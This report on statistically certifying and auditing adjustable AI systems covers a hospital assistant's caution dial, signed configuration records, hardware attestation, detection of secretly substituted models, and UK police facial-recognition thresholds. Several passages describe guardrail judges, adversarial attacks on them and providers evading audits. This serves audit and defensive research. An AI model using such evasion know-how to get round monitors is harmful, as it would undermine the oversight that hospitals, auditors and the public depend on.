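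The Omnibus calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. The AI Office was still developing guidelines on modification and responsibility in June 2026, according to Schnurr in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*. These guidelines could settle whether a setting in the developer's menu counts as planned, which would be the most useful answer for most hospitals.

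## How much testing supports a claim about a whole range

If a developer has the caution dial's whole range assessed at the start, hospitals don't need a new assessment later. But the developer has to show that the assistant meets its requirements at every setting, including those nobody tested. The number of tests needed depends on when the developer chooses the range and what it knows about how failures change with the setting.

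Suppose the developer must show with 95% confidence that the assistant's failure rate is below 1%. This means that if the true rate at some approved setting is 1% or more, the testing plan may lead to approval at most 5% of the time.

### One setting

Let p be the true failure rate at one setting. If the test messages are independent of one another, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. The plan must rarely pass an assistant with p = 0.01, so n has to satisfy

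(1−0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the developer needs 299 tests without a failure. An assistant with a higher failure rate would pass less often.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also gets 299 for tests that try to provoke harmful answers. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) calculates that 299 flawless runs support a success rate just over 99% (99.0031%), and that a single failure lowers the supported rate to 98.4%.

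Stricter limits need proportionally more tests. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 tests without an error, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026). As a rule of thumb, n error-free tests support a limit of about 3/n. Kaur shows that this becomes impractical for very rare harms. If a harm is estimated to occur in fewer than about 14 of every million tests, even 100,000 tests without the harm would not double the odds that the true rate is half that estimate.

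The requirement also determines which messages count as tests. If the assistant must miss fewer than 1% of emergencies, the developer needs 299 emergencies. If one message in 100 describes an emergency, a random sample would need about 30,000 messages to contain that many, so the developer would probably collect emergencies separately.

### Eleven settings

Suppose the developer names 11 settings in advance, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and asks the certifier to approve all of them or none. The certifier runs 299 tests at each setting, or 3,289 in total, and approves the settings only if every test passes.

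The developer doesn't need to correct for the number of settings. An approval is wrong only if at least one setting has a true failure rate of 1% or more. The assistant would have to pass all 299 tests at that setting, which happens at most 5% of the time. Testing the other ten settings can only give it more chances to fail, so the risk of a wrong approval stays at or below 5%. This holds even if the messages are the same at each setting, so the developer can reuse one set of 299 messages at all 11 settings.

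The argument fails if the developer looks at the results and then asks for approval of whichever settings passed. Suppose the assistant fails 1% of the time at all 11 settings and the developer tests each setting with new messages. There is about a 43% chance that at least one setting passes, in which case the developer would ask for approval of a setting that doesn't meet the requirement. The FDA warns drug companies about the same problem in clinical trials, where measuring more outcomes makes a false conclusion about at least one of them more likely.

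The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of settings. Each setting may now pass wrongly at most 0.05/11, or about 0.45%, of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05/11, so n = 537

The total rises to 5,907 tests. The developer can then keep any settings that pass, such as those from 0.2 to 0.8, with at most a 5% chance that any of them breaks the limit. Naming the range in advance requires 2,618 fewer tests, but the developer would then lose the whole approval if a single test failed at 0.9.

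### Plans that allow some failures

Demanding zero failures also rejects good systems. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the limit, has a 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%, chance of passing all 299 tests at one setting. If the developer uses different messages at each setting, the chance of passing all 3,289 tests is only about 4%. Reusing the same messages would raise this to 74% if the same ones caused the failures at every setting, but the developer can't count on the failures matching.

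A better plan allows k failures at each setting and runs enough extra tests to compensate. The developer needs the smallest n for which an assistant with a 1% failure rate would have k or fewer failures at most 5% of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. The table shows the result for 11 settings that the developer names in advance, each tested with new messages.

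| Failures allowed per setting | Tests per setting | Total tests | Chance of approval if the true rate is 0.1% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,289 | 4% |
| 1 | 473 | 5,203 | 39% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,908 | 75% |
| 3 | 773 | 8,503 | 91% |

All four plans protect patients equally well by this standard, since each wrongly approves an assistant at most 5% of the time. The extra tests reduce the developer's risk of having a safe assistant rejected. Allowing three failures per setting is a sensible choice for a developer that expects a true failure rate near 0.1%.

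An assistant that fails 0.5% of the time also meets the requirement, but it would almost never pass the last plan, because it could fail no more than three times at each of the 11 settings. To have a 90% chance of approval, its developer would need to run well over 4,000 tests at each setting, so improving the assistant might be cheaper than proving that it already complies.

The developer must choose a plan before testing. Suppose it runs 299 tests, sees one failure, and then runs 174 more to reach the 473 that allow one failure. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 2.6% chance of passing only on the second, so the total risk of wrongly approving it is 7.6%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes that testers who decide when to stop based on the results need a procedure designed for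 that.

### Choosing the range after the results

Fixed-sequence testing lets the developer choose the range afterward without the Bonferroni correction. The developer writes down an order for the settings before testing, such as 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 and so on outward. It then runs 299 tests at each setting in that order and stops at the first setting that fails. All the settings before that one are certified.

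This works because the procedure can make a mistaken certification only if the first setting that truly breaks the limit passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. All the settings before it in the order are acceptable, and the procedure reaches the ones after it only if it passes. The method is established in medicine, and FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* lists it as one way to handle several outcomes in a drug trial.

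The weakness of a single sequence is that one unlucky failure ends all further testing. If the assistant fails a test at 0.3, the developer can't certify 0.8 either, although the two settings have little to do with each other. The developer could instead run one sequence upward from 0.5 and another downward from 0.4, allowing each a 2.5% risk, so that a failure in one doesn't affect the other. This takes 368 clean tests per setting, or at most 4,048 in total.

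*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned these ideas into a general method for machine learning. The developer lists the candidate settings and assumes that each one's failure rate exceeds the limit. For each setting, the developer then calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were exactly at the limit. A small p-value is evidence that the setting is acceptable. The developer uses Bonferroni, fixed-sequence testing or a similar procedure to decide which settings to certify.

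For example, one failure in 600 tests gives a p-value of 1.7% against the 1% limit. The setting would pass in a fixed sequence, which requires a p-value below 5%, but would fail under the Bonferroni correction for 11 settings, which requires one below 0.45%.

Learn then Test is well suited to certifying a range because its guarantee covers all the certified settings together. With 95% confidence, none of them exceeds the limit, so a hospital can choose any of them, even after studying the test results. The failure rate doesn't have to rise or fall steadily along the dial. The guarantee covers only the certified settings, not those between them.

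A related method, conformal risk control, is less suitable. It steps through a dial's settings in order and picks the first with a low enough measured loss, and its standard guarantee requires that the loss never rise from one setting to the next. Angelopoulos (2026) writes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the method "can fail arbitrarily badly" if the loss can go up and down. If many of the settings are bad, one may look good by chance.

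Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, calculate how large this error can be. With 10,000 test cases, the expected failure rate could exceed the target by up to 1.8 percentage points for 100 settings and 1.9 points for 200. A finer list of settings therefore adds little to the possible error, but both figures are larger than the assistant's 1% limit. The result also applies only to the one setting that the method picks, so it wouldn't cover settings that hospitals choose themselves.

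### Three dials

If the assistant has three dials with 11 positions each, there are 11³ = 1,331 combinations. Approving all or none of them takes 299 clean tests per combination, or 397,969 in total. Choosing the acceptable combinations after testing, with the Bonferroni correction, takes 1,014 per combination, or about 1.35 million in total. Going from one dial to three raises the corrected number of tests per combination only from 537 to 1,014, but it multiplies the number of combinations by 121.

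An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% has practically no chance of passing 397,969 tests without a failure. It would pass about 91% of the time under a plan that allows seven failures in 1,312 tests at each combination, but that plan requires about 1.7 million tests. Software can generate and grade that many answers if the grader is reliable enough, but developers would have to repeat the tests after every update to the model.

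Offering fewer combinations is usually more practical. Three dials with four positions each make 64 combinations, which need 19,136 clean tests. The developer could instead offer ten named presets, each setting all three dials, and test only those.

### Between the tested settings

Testing at dial settings of 0.5 and 0.6 does not by itself show how often the system fails at 0.55. To support a claim about the settings in between, the developer also needs to know something about how the failure rate F(d) changes with the dial setting d.

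Suppose the developer knows that F changes by at most L per unit of the dial, a condition that mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. If it has tested positions a and b, then for any d between them

F(d) ≤ F(a) + L(d − a)

F(d) ≤ F(b) + L(b − d)

Averaging the two lines gives

F(d) ≤ ½[F(a) + F(b)] + ½L(b − a)

*Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (2026) applies this argument to a statistical problem in which the worst value may lie between two grid points. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) surveys similar methods for extending results from a grid of samples to a whole range.

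For the caution dial, suppose L = 0.1, so the failure rate can change by at most 10 percentage points over the full dial. With settings 0.1 apart, the rate in a gap can exceed the average of its two neighbors by at most 0.5 percentage points. The developer must therefore show a rate below 0.5%, instead of 1%, at each tested setting. This takes 598 clean tests per setting, or 6,578 in total. The all-or-nothing argument still holds, because a failure rate of 1% anywhere on the dial would imply a rate of at least 0.5% at the nearest tested setting.

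Testing 21 settings instead of 11 would require fewer tests per setting (398) but more in total (8,358). Testing only six would leave gaps in which the rate could rise by a full percentage point, so no number of clean tests would be enough.

With several dials, the rate can rise more between tested settings. With three dials and L = 0.1 for each, the rate in the middle of a gap could be 1.5 percentage points higher than at the nearest tested combinations, so even 1,331 combinations would be too few. With 21 positions per dial, the developer would need about 11 million tests.

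A sudden change in behavior makes L very large. If the failure rate jumps from 1% to 50% between settings 0.80 and 0.82, L is at least 24.5, and the developer would have to test more than 1,200 settings on a single dial. Testing settings 0.1 apart can't rule out such a jump, because the results show only the average slope between each pair of settings.

A value for L therefore has to come from how the dial works. In the simplified steering model, each unit of α triples the odds of one word over another. If a single choice between those two words decides whether the assistant fails, the failure rate can change by at most (ln 3)/4, or about 27 percentage points, per unit. Full-sized models don't follow this formula closely, so the limit isn't reliable for them.

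Developers can also build a dial whose failure rate at every setting can be calculated from the rates at its two ends. Suppose the software randomly sends each message to a cautious version of the assistant with probability λ and otherwise to a freer version. The failure rate is then exactly (1−λ)F₀ + λF₁, where F₀ and F₁ are the failure rates of the freer and the cautious version. If both rates are below 1%, so is the rate at every setting in between. However, two patients who ask the same question could by chance get answers from different versions, and a hospital might reasonably refuse to accept that.

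If the developer knows that F only rises or only falls along the dial, testing the ends is enough. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) proves a similar result for safety margins in automatic control, where certifying one margin also certifies every larger one.

The assistant might need only two sets of tests. Suppose it refers every message whose urgency score reaches a threshold, and it must miss fewer than 1% of emergencies and needlessly refer fewer than 10% of routine messages. The developer would test 299 emergencies at the least cautious setting and 29 routine messages at the most cautious. If neither set produced a failure, those 328 tests would cover every threshold in between.

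This shortcut is safe for a threshold, but using it for steering requires further evidence. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), refusals of unsafe requests rose with steering strength up to a point and then collapsed. Developers also can't assume that a range that is safe for one model is safe for another. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026), the largest safe strength varied from 0 to 8 depending on the model and the programming language.

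If the developer knows neither L nor the direction of the curve, tests at separate points guarantee nothing about the settings between them. The simplest solution is to let hospitals choose only the 11 tested settings.

### Searching for the worst setting

A certifier can use early results to decide where to test next, rather than testing every combination equally. For example, Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting. Successive halving tests many settings briefly and spends the remaining tests on the most promising ones. Developers normally use these methods to find the best setting, but a certifier could use them to find the setting that performs worst.

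For the 1,331 combinations, a certifier might run 20 messages at each, then 200 at each of the 100 combinations with the most failures, and finally 1,000 at each of the worst ten. This takes 56,620 tests, about a seventh as many as the all-or-nothing plan.

A search like this can easily mislead. If every combination truly fails 1% of the time, at least one will probably fail three or more of its first 20 tests and appear to fail at least 15% of the time. The certifier must test that combination on new messages to find out whether the result was bad luck. Conversely, a combination that truly fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing all of its first 20 tests, and the search might then never return to it.

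A search can show that a range is unacceptable, but finding no failures doesn't prove that the range is safe. Similarly, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that tuning methods such as Bayesian optimization are good at improving average performance but don't guarantee that the selected setting is reliable. They use these methods only to propose candidates, which they check with a procedure like Learn then Test.

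Kaur proposes a way to measure how much evidence a search provides when it finds no failures. Suppose a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and also reports a failure in 10% of acceptable systems. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark needs roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. If the search also reported failures in 90% of acceptable systems, finding nothing would not change the odds.

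A certifier could estimate these rates by planting a bad setting in some copies of the assistant and counting how often the search finds it. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the search could miss them more often than estimated.

### Every setting or the average

If the certifier accepts a claim about the average failure rate across settings, the developer needs far fewer tests. The developer picks a random setting for each of 299 test messages. If no test fails, the average failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, no matter how many settings there are.

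A setting can be very bad even when the average failure rate is below 1%. With 11 settings, one could fail almost 11% of the time if the others never failed. With 1,331 combinations, 13 could fail on every message. If a hospital leaves its dial at one of those settings, its patients face that setting's failure rate, not the average.

The average also depends on how often each setting is used. If the developer tests all settings equally but most hospitals choose 0.8, the result may not describe what most patients experience. Weighting the tests by actual use would fix this, but the weights would become outdated as hospitals changed their settings. An average weighted by use still makes sense for estimating total harm across all hospitals.

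An intermediate claim limits the share of bad settings. Suppose the certifier draws 62 of the 1,331 combinations at random and runs 299 new messages at each. If no test fails, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the combinations break the 1% limit. This takes 18,538 tests instead of 397,969, but up to 66 combinations could still be bad, and the certifier wouldn't know which. Farzaneh and Simeone similarly distinguish a guarantee that no selected setting is unreliable from one that the expected share of unreliable settings is small.

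For a medical assistant, the guarantee should cover every setting a hospital can choose. The weaker claims are more suitable where a bad setting would cause little harm and users would notice it quickly.

### Results for language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, usually to choose one configuration and with much looser limits than 1%.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, used Learn then Test to choose a system prompt for a model that blocks attacks on other AI systems. Prompts have no natural order, so the researchers couldn't test them in a fixed sequence. Instead, they generated 20 prompts and applied the Bonferroni correction, with 90% confidence and a limit of 10%, 20% or 30% on missed attacks. They tried each limit with two models and two datasets, and in 4 of the 12 cases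 they could not certify any of the prompts.

They then tried rewriting the prompts in response to the certification results. This would normally invalidate the test, because the new prompts would adapt to the test cases. To prevent that, their procedure gives the program that writes the prompts only a success signal or, after a failure, a rounded result, and it limits how many failures the program can learn from. This method certified a prompt in all 12 cases. At the 10% limit with GPT-4o-mini, however, the certified prompt let through only 58% of the harmless inputs in one dataset, compared with 84% for the best certified prompt from the fixed list.

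Without a procedure like this one, the developer of the hospital assistant would need new messages each time it fixed the assistant after a failed test.

Reasoning length has a natural order, so it suits fixed-sequence testing. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) tested limits on reasoning from the longest to the shortest. They counted a loss when shorter reasoning made the model miss a question it would have answered correctly with full reasoning, and they allowed losses on at most 5% of questions. Under this requirement, the method needs at least 59 questions without a loss, so with only 50 it could not certify any shorter limit. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) let the user set an acceptable error rate, then calculate when the model should stop reasoning, either because it is confident or because it is making too little progress.

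More testing doesn't help if the system fails too often. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested up to 200 confidence thresholds in each of 716 configurations of models, tasks and scoring methods. At strict targets, only 51 to 80 configurations could be certified, depending on the statistical method. Kotte shows that if a model's error rate is μ and the limit is α, the model must decline to answer at least (μ−α)/(1−α) of the inputs. If the hospital assistant gave unsafe answers to 3% of messages, it would have to refer at least 2% of them to a nurse to meet a 1% limit, and 2% would be enough only if it would have answered every referred message unsafely.

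### Inputs like those tested

These guarantees hold only if the messages in use come from the same mix as the test messages. If a hospital's patients write differently or have different illnesses, the 95% confidence no longer applies.

A certified setting can miss its target by a wide margin when the questions change. Dong and colleagues certified a reasoning limit on one set of questions and used it on another. The loss exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 pairs and reached 50.8% of the questions in the worst case. Limits from tasks that needed little reasoning were usually too short for tasks that needed more. Repeating the certification on the new questions brought the average loss below the target in every pair. In Kotte's study, thresholds from one dataset missed the target on another in 14 of 16 cases.

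The test messages must also be independent. A developer might write 30 descriptions of emergencies and have a language model rephrase each one ten times. If the assistant handles all versions of a description alike, the resulting 300 messages provide only as much evidence as 30 tests. The supported limit would then be 9.5% instead of 1%.

Attackers don't send a random sample of messages either. Jawad and colleagues let an attacker try up to 100 variations of each attack. Prompts from two ordinary optimization methods eventually let 80% of the attacks through, while the prompt certified at the 10% limit let through at most 7%. This result is encouraging, but the researchers stress that their guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts.

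A hospital can partly address the difference in patients by testing its chosen setting on its own messages. It may be able to collect 299 routine messages in a few days. But a small hospital that receives two messages about emergencies a week would need almost three years to collect 299 of them, so it would have to rely on the developer's tests for emergencies, where failures matter most.

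## What an audit has to cover when settings can move

Test results apply only to the system and settings that the developer tested. An auditor who visits a hospital therefore has to find out which settings its AI assistant has, what they are set to now, and whether the hospital is running the tested model.

### A register of settings

The audit starts with a list of everything that can change the assistant's behavior. For the hospital assistant, it might look like this.

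| Setting | Certified limits and default | Who can change it | What enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 0.2 to 0.8 at high effort, 0.4 to 0.7 at low effort; default 0.5 | Hospital administrators | The developer's server rejects other values |
| Reasoning effort | Low or high; default high | Hospital administrators | The server rejects low effort if caution is outside 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Hospital's part of the system prompt | Clinic names and opening hours; default blank | Hospital administrators | The form has no space for other instructions |
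| Content filter | Medium only | The developer | The server refuses overrides in single requests |
| Model version | One named version | The developer | The server checks the model file when it starts |

The auditor also needs the list of setting combinations that the developer tested, because a system can fail even when each setting is within its own limits. The default settings matter because some hospitals will never change them.

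The auditor should test the limits as well as read about them, much as EPA inspectors may buy engines to see whether mechanics can get past the stops that limit adjustments. For example, it takes a few seconds to send the server a caution value of 0.1 and see whether the server accepts it. The auditor should also check that permitted changes have an effect, because some services accept a temperature setting and then ignore it. The hardest part is finding settings that the developer left off the list, such as a filter override sent with each request.

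### Signed records and trusted hardware

The auditor then has to link this list to the system that answers patients. The simplest method is a signed configuration record. Software computes a hash from the model version, the prompt and the value of every setting. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters any of these. The software signs the hash with a secret key, and the auditor checks the signature with the matching public key. If each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can delete an earlier change without breaking the chain. *AI Identity* (2026) describes tamper-evident logs of this kind that span several organizations, and security chips that record how a computer started and how it is configured while running.

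A signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record could have been false when it was signed. A server could sign an entry giving the caution setting as 0.5 while running at 0.1.

Hardware attestation addresses part of this problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how it works. A trusted execution environment is an isolated region of a computer that even the operating system can't read. The processor keeps a measurement of the code and data loaded there, typically a chain of hashes, and signs a report of it with a key traceable to the chip's manufacturer. If the measurement matches the one from the tested system, the auditor has evidence that the same software is running, without visiting the data center or seeing the model's weights.

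*Attestable Audits* (2025) runs the safety benchmarks themselves inside the protected region of such hardware, so outsiders can verify the results while the model and the test questions stay private. A hospital could then check that its assistant has the same measurement as the audited one.

If the measurement of an adjustable system included the position of its caution dial, every permitted change would look like tampering. The developer could instead measure the weights and the program that enforces the limits, and have that program sign a separate record of each new dial position.

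Attestation has two main weaknesses, according to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026). The auditor has to trust the hardware vendor and whoever checks the reports, and the report identifies a particular model only if the operator includes the model file in the measurement, which not all operators do. A report that covers only how the machine started would look the same after someone replaced the model. The auditor's list of approved measurements also has to be current, or a version the developer has withdrawn could still pass.

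Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation could reduce dependence on hardware vendors, but *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes one such method, zero-knowledge proofs, as prohibitively resource-intensive.

### Testing from the outside

Many auditors can't get signed records or hardware reports. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors of commercial services typically see only a fixed user interface, with no control over sampling or access to internal logs. They can still test statistically whether the answers come from the model the provider advertises. Most research on such tests concerns companies that resell access to models and could save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model.

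Honest providers make this difficult because they run the same model at different temperatures, with different default prompts and penalties for repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026) separates changes that affect every answer from changes that affect only some. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates a score for each answer the provider returned:

z = (observed surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

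Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a text, so unlikely texts have high surprisal. If an answer's surprisal is 185, the expected value is 150 and the standard deviation is 10, its z-score is 3.5. The method finds the temperature at which the sum of all the answers' z-scores is closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings. The provider fails if more answers still score above 3 than honest versions of the model produce under a range of ordinary configurations.

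The researchers tried this on 26 honest services running two open-weight models, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. They also simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with a different model. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these providers in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. Two earlier tests, calibrated to tolerate the same honest configurations, caught none in the main comparison.

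The test performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, and the requests used ordinary user settings. It never detected a 10% substitution rate, even with 400 requests. This is worrying for certifiers because the test might also miss the substitution if a hospital received some answers from last year's version of the assistant.

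*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach that doesn't require the model's weights. The auditor repeatedly asks a service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models have characteristic preferences, so the auditor compares the distribution of choices with that of a trusted copy. The paper reports high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, using five questions and 250 requests per audit. For each of the four models in its cost analysis, an audit cost less than five cents once the auditor had stored the trusted copy's answers.

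This test can also fail a service that runs the right model with a different system prompt or other settings. Miao and colleagues point out that the test can't determine whether the provider replaced the model or changed something else. *API-TAIL*, by contrast, tolerates ordinary changes in settings by design, so a hospital could change the temperature or add a default prompt without causing an alarm. An auditor can't use either test to determine which settings are in use.

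A record of the hospital's settings makes the comparison with a trusted copy more useful. If the record gives caution as 0.5, the auditor sets the trusted copy to 0.5 and sends both systems the same borderline messages. Suppose the trusted copy refers the ibuprofen question to a nurse in 20 of 50 attempts and the hospital's assistant refers it in 35 of 50. Chance would produce a difference that large only about three times in a thousand, so the model, the prompt or the dial doesn't match the record.

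For assistants that act through other software, the tools they choose are another kind of evidence. *AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests could lead to false accusations against honest providers, so it identifies models by their tool choices in standard situations. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of model versions it tested. For the hospital assistant, a natural comparison would be whether it answers or opens a referral.

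Failing any of these tests is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing. If an auditor checked 200 honest hospitals with a test that has a 5% false alarm rate, about ten would fail. A dishonest provider could also recognize the test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Questions that look like ordinary patients' messages would be harder to recognize than requests to pick a color.

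### The police threshold

UK police forces use a system with this kind of adjustable setting to search for suspects. They compare an image, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. Cognitec's software gives each comparison a similarity score, and a threshold determines which photographs the software returns as possible matches. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police make around 25,000 searches a month, and a trained operator and an investigating officer must check any match.

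The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought the algorithm and provides it to the police forces. In a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), a minister said the Home Office, as provider, had commissioned an independent test so that the forces using the system could assure themselves that they were meeting their legal duty on equality.

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) reports photographing 401 volunteers and searching for them among about 180,000 custody images. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer. In 3,914 more, it didn't, so any match was a false positive.

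| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

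When the threshold is lowered from 0.90 to 0.70, the system finds about 8 more of every 100 people searched for who are in the database, but it also returns a false match in a third of the searches for people who aren't. A false match could make someone in the custody photographs a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

Which groups do worse also depends on the threshold. At 0.90 the software falsely matches nobody, but among people in the database, it finds 97.9% of those who are Asian, 91.3% of those who are White and 86.9% of those who are Black. At 0.80 it finds nearly everyone, but its false positive rate is 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

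Which setting is fairer depends on whether a rule limits the ratio between groups' false positive rates or the gap between them. At 0.80, the rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for White people, and the gap is about 5 percentage points. Moving to 0.70 reduces the ratio to about four but widens the gap to 39 points. The gap seems the better measure of harm here, since false matches are more common for every group at 0.70. The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise, because the rate for White people is 0.04%, with a standard error just as large.

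These figures don't carry over directly to police work. The test photographs were mostly of good quality, and the real database is about 100 times larger. NPL says forces may need to tune the threshold to the quality of their images. Each group's share of false matches also depends on the mix of searches. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches when each group appeared equally often in the searches, but 9% when NPL reweighted the searches to resemble police arrests.

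Police chiefs changed the facial recognition threshold twice while the results were still private. NPL shared its first findings with the Home Office between March and October 2024, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to National Police Chiefs' Council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later.

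At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The documents don't show how many of those matches were correct. NPL's results suggest that a higher threshold removes far more false matches than true ones. But blurred security camera images score lower than the volunteers' photographs, so the police could also have lost many genuine leads.

The public still couldn't tell which setting the police were using when the Home Office published NPL's report in December 2025. The Home Office said that "at the operational setting" the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches, and that it was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It didn't publish the threshold and refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey. In NPL's table, finding the right person in 99% or more of searches corresponds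 to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. In that range, the false positive rate for Black women runs from 9.9% to at least 71.6%, so the meaning of "a limited set of circumstances" depends heavily on the setting.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, didn't know about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the office called it disappointing that nobody had told it until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

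The Home Office responded by buying a new algorithm that "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", reissuing the police guidance and asking the police inspectorate to investigate. The algorithm planned for the new national service is made by Idemia, and NPL tested it separately (Home Office's *Summary* (2025)). An auditor would still have to confirm that forces actually use the settings with no significant variation. Police can already adjust the settings for live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera. NPL recommends a threshold of 0.64 for it, but some systems use 0.6, and forces can lower the threshold without a judge's approval, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

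### Whether automated graders can follow a moving standard

A face search has a correct answer, but somebody has to judge whether an assistant's reply is acceptable, and the right judgment may depend on the setting. A hospital wants the assistant to refer the ibuprofen question to a nurse when the setting is 0.8, but the same referral is a needless delay at 0.3. Developers usually have another language model grade the replies, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. The auditor would give this grader a different grading standard for each setting.

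Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 LLM judges follow a new standard. The judges had to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy, which the researchers then changed. One new version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another treated every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including neutral requests for information. On 779 prompts in four languages, the new policies required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5% on average. They also did about as well with no policy as with the original one, which suggests that they were mostly applying a standard learned in training.

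The graders could follow instructions that didn't conflict with that training. When the policy defined only ball sports as unsafe, most classified every sample correctly. Renaming the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe" more than doubled how far the graders adjusted to the new policies, though they still didn't adjust fully. Choosing the most accurate grader wouldn't solve the problem, because accuracy on the ordinary policy didn't reliably predict how well a grader adjusted.

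With errors of this size, an auditor couldn't verify a strict limit on failures. Suppose an auditor uses a grader to mark 1,000 answers at a new caution setting, where the marking standard should change 150 verdicts, and the grader changes only 50. Even if all 50 changes are right, 100 verdicts are wrong, so the auditor couldn't use them to show that the failure rate was below 1%. The study covered general safety policies. A grader might adjust better to a standard for referring medical questions, but an auditor would have to check that.

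The check should use answers that clinicians have already marked under each standard, especially those whose verdict changes between settings. Neutral labels are an easy improvement. Requirements that stay the same at every setting, such as telling a patient with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance, avoid the problem, so a certifier has good reason to rely on them where it can.

### Which version the testers used

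The way testers access a model can also change what they are testing. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search services on common voter questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

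Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in a nonprofit's test, because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the website (NPR, November 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*). If so, the missing safeguards don't explain most of the errors. To settle this, an auditor would have to ask the same questions on both interfaces on the same dates and compare the results.

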